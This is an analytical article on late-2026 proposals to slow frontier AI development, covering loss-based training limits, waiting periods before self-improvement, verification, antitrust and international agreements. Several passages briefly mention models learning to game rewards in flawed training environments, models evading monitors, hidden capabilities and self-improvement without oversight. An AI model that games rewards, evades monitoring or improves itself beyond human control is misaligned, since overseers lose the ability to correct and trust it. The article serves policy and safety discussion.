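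Sam Altman matched the first step for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies joined President Trump on 29 September in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of those measures limits a company's speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

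On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that they named no outside verifier, so competitors have only OpenAI's word that the pause happened.

### A waiting period

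On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for US legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it for AI research. The legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on Reuters. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

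Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each new model with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow the company by about 13%. A 90-day wait would double the cycle and halve the pace. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep using the older model while they waited.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is about right for Anthropic's experiment, which Amodei called a small first step, but too harsh for the 60 to 90 days he wants written into law.

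### What pretraining loss measures

A waiting period restricts what a company does with a finished model, whereas Pachocki wants to use a score called pretraining loss to limit how capable the models that developers train can be.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good results on tasks such as writing code. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The model's overall loss is the average over all tokens, and its perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to that average.

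The table works this out for two models and a text of three tokens.

| Token | Probability from weaker model | Loss | Probability from stronger model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.69 | 80% | 0.22 |
| Second | 25% | 1.39 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Third | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Average loss | | 0.92 | | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | | 2.5 | | 1.7 |

A perplexity of 2.5 means that the weaker model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both measures.

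OpenAI runs this test on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to the Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. That is a drop in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in the score can correspond to large differences in ability.

The score has lately been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the decline at about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and 0.156 a year since February. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity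 As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

### Pachocki's common limits

When Pachocki published OpenAI's curve on 22 November, he predicted that further transformative abilities would appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he could not say which. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers would then set the next limit.

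How long each limit lasted would thus depend on progress in safety research, not on a set date. The score also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model. A cap on computing power, by contrast, would miss gains from better methods. Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that this is far less than outsiders had estimated. California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ figure to define a frontier model.

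Pachocki acknowledged that companies' scores are hard to compare. One reason, Davidmanheim explains, is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens, its average loss is 0.90. If the other splits it into 130, its average is 0.69, and it appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, but each company also tests on its own code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could easily put together a shared test. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a model trained on it would score too well.

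Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, so developers would be guessing whether a limit of 0.70 was too late or needlessly early.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the exchange of data and wrote that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement (RSI) without human oversight, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the limit.

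Loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Faisal reports that Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

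Companies could also cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that a developer could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from honest changes in method.

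Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results can learn to earn the rewards in ways nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He would keep tracking loss but add three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators embedded in the companies would check the figures. These measures could also support Amodei's waiting period.

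Kaplan's set covers more of the danger than loss does, but parts of it are much harder to measure precisely. Estimates of acceleration vary widely, as METR found at Anthropic, so a company accused of exceeding a limit on acceleration could easily dispute the accusation.

Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would accept a cap on loss despite its faults. They argue that even an incomplete limit would slow progress and that developers could extend it later. But they think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems even with the cap in place.

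Larsen and colleagues also warn of an "overhang", meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. If training methods became three times as efficient during a year under the cap, a company that then broke the limit could apply the whole gain to its next model. Anyone who stole the methods could do the same. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on better pretraining methods. Outsiders would find that limit much harder to check than a single score.

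### Checking that others have slowed down

Anthropic thinks it would be difficult to detect a secret training run, and harder still to prove that none is taking place. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures do not show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Both tasks use the same chips, electricity and engineers.

Cheating could also pay very well, because a company that kept going while the others paused might take the lead. Suppose a company would gain G if it cheated undetected and lose L if someone caught it. With a probability p of being caught, cheating has a negative expected value only if:

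p > G / (G + L)

If a company would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose by being caught, inspectors need more than a 50% chance of catching it to deter it. If the gain is ten times the loss, they need a chance above 91%. Heavier penalties would therefore help as much as better inspection, but a company that expected to win a decisive lead might not fear any penalty.

Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment about the pace of development. They could learn which models a company is training and ask staff about anything unusual. They could start with Anthropic's promised six-week delay and state publicly in January whether the company had waited to pretrain its next model. Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the pretraining code and data to look for manipulation of the loss. Auditors could also give a model extra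 training to find out whether its developer had hidden any of its abilities from capability tests.

Those methods depend on a company letting inspectors in, and they cannot find a laboratory that nobody has declared. Checks on the hardware could help. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and test whether the snapshots matched the developer's account of its training. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that a country could not build up a secret stock. The scheme works best for huge training runs on many chips, and it would be less effective if better training methods made those runs smaller.

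### The missile treaty as a model

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement on complex technology. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country.

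Inspectors at a missile factory's gate did work similar to that of evaluators inside an AI company, but the inspectors' job was simpler. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding a single one proved a violation. Under a pacing agreement, companies would keep training models, and inspectors would have to distinguish permitted training runs from forbidden ones. Missiles are also easier to count than AI models, which a developer can copy in minutes. And the treaty had two main parties, while a slowdown would need several companies as well as their governments.

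The treaty did not last, either. Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019. Anthropic points out that such regimes took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long. A single company can pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who is in the lead.

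### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree to slow down could also break competition law. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, since customers may end up paying more for less. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

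Public support for the same policy is weak evidence of a secret deal, particularly when the companies kept releasing models. A joint promise not to train beyond a certain loss would look much more like the agreement the subscribers allege. Companies could reduce the legal risk by each adopting a limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. But a limit that any company can drop at will gives competitors little reassurance. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

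A law that set the limit would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. The antitrust objection is therefore a stronger argument against private agreements than against slowing down. A law would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down.

### China and the least careful developers

Many opponents of a slowdown fear that it would give the lead to China or to the least careful company. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. Amodei still regards a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

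If one side slows down alone, it can gain no more time for safety research than the length of its lead, unless something slows its competitors too. Suppose US companies are nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors. If they stop completely, the competitors catch up after nine months. If they work at half speed, the competitors catch up after 18 months, by which time the US companies have made nine months' worth of progress. Either way, the US companies gain nine extra months for safety research before losing the lead.

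Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He would protect the US lead with controls on chip exports, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the US government to negotiate a deal with China. If the talks failed, he would have development resume as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, which nobody can reliably estimate.

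Chinese authorities have endorsed human control of AI without endorsing a slowdown. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control at all times. A safety framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2025 included preventing a loss of control among its principles. But the 2023 initiative also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Chinese officials could see Amodei's combination of talks and export controls as this kind of obstruction, which would make his third step harder.

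The US and Chinese governments have begun with a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up around a Chinese state visit in September, and Amodei welcomed them. The hotline would not limit anyone's research, but it would give each government some practice in telling the other about accidents.

### The Manchester Compact and red lines

The United Kingdom is seeking agreement among more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

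The G20 includes both the United States and China, an advantage over any agreement among democracies. However, its declarations are not legally binding, and Burnham's outline contains no limit on the pace of development. The compact could still make a later limit easier to introduce, because countries that had already agreed to disclose incidents and accept independent checks would have some of the systems it would need.

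Earlier international appeals explicitly mentioned self-improvement. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, governments had not done so.

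AI researchers are divided over red lines, and the Beijing wording shows how hard they are to define. A company whose agents designed an entire successor could claim to comply if one employee approved the plan and helped start the run. A ban would permit almost everything that Anthropic calls RSI unless it specified what the employee must understand and what they must be able to refuse.

### What the public would need to see

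Anthropic writes that for a pause to be credible, its terms must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If companies published those terms, outsiders could notice when someone loosened them. If the terms were private, the companies could quietly raise a limit they all wanted to escape. Publication would also help a court or regulator distinguish a safety measure from a cartel.

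Publishing loss curves regularly would add a rough check. Mowshowitz argues that the figures need not be comparable between companies at first, because each company's own trend is informative. If a company promised to stop at a certain loss and then published a lower one, anyone could see the breach. But a company could leave out its best internal model, so evaluators with inside access would have to confirm that every model was included. Employees who knew of a hidden model would need legal protection to report it, and California's law protects only some of them.

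Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss curve would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days later.
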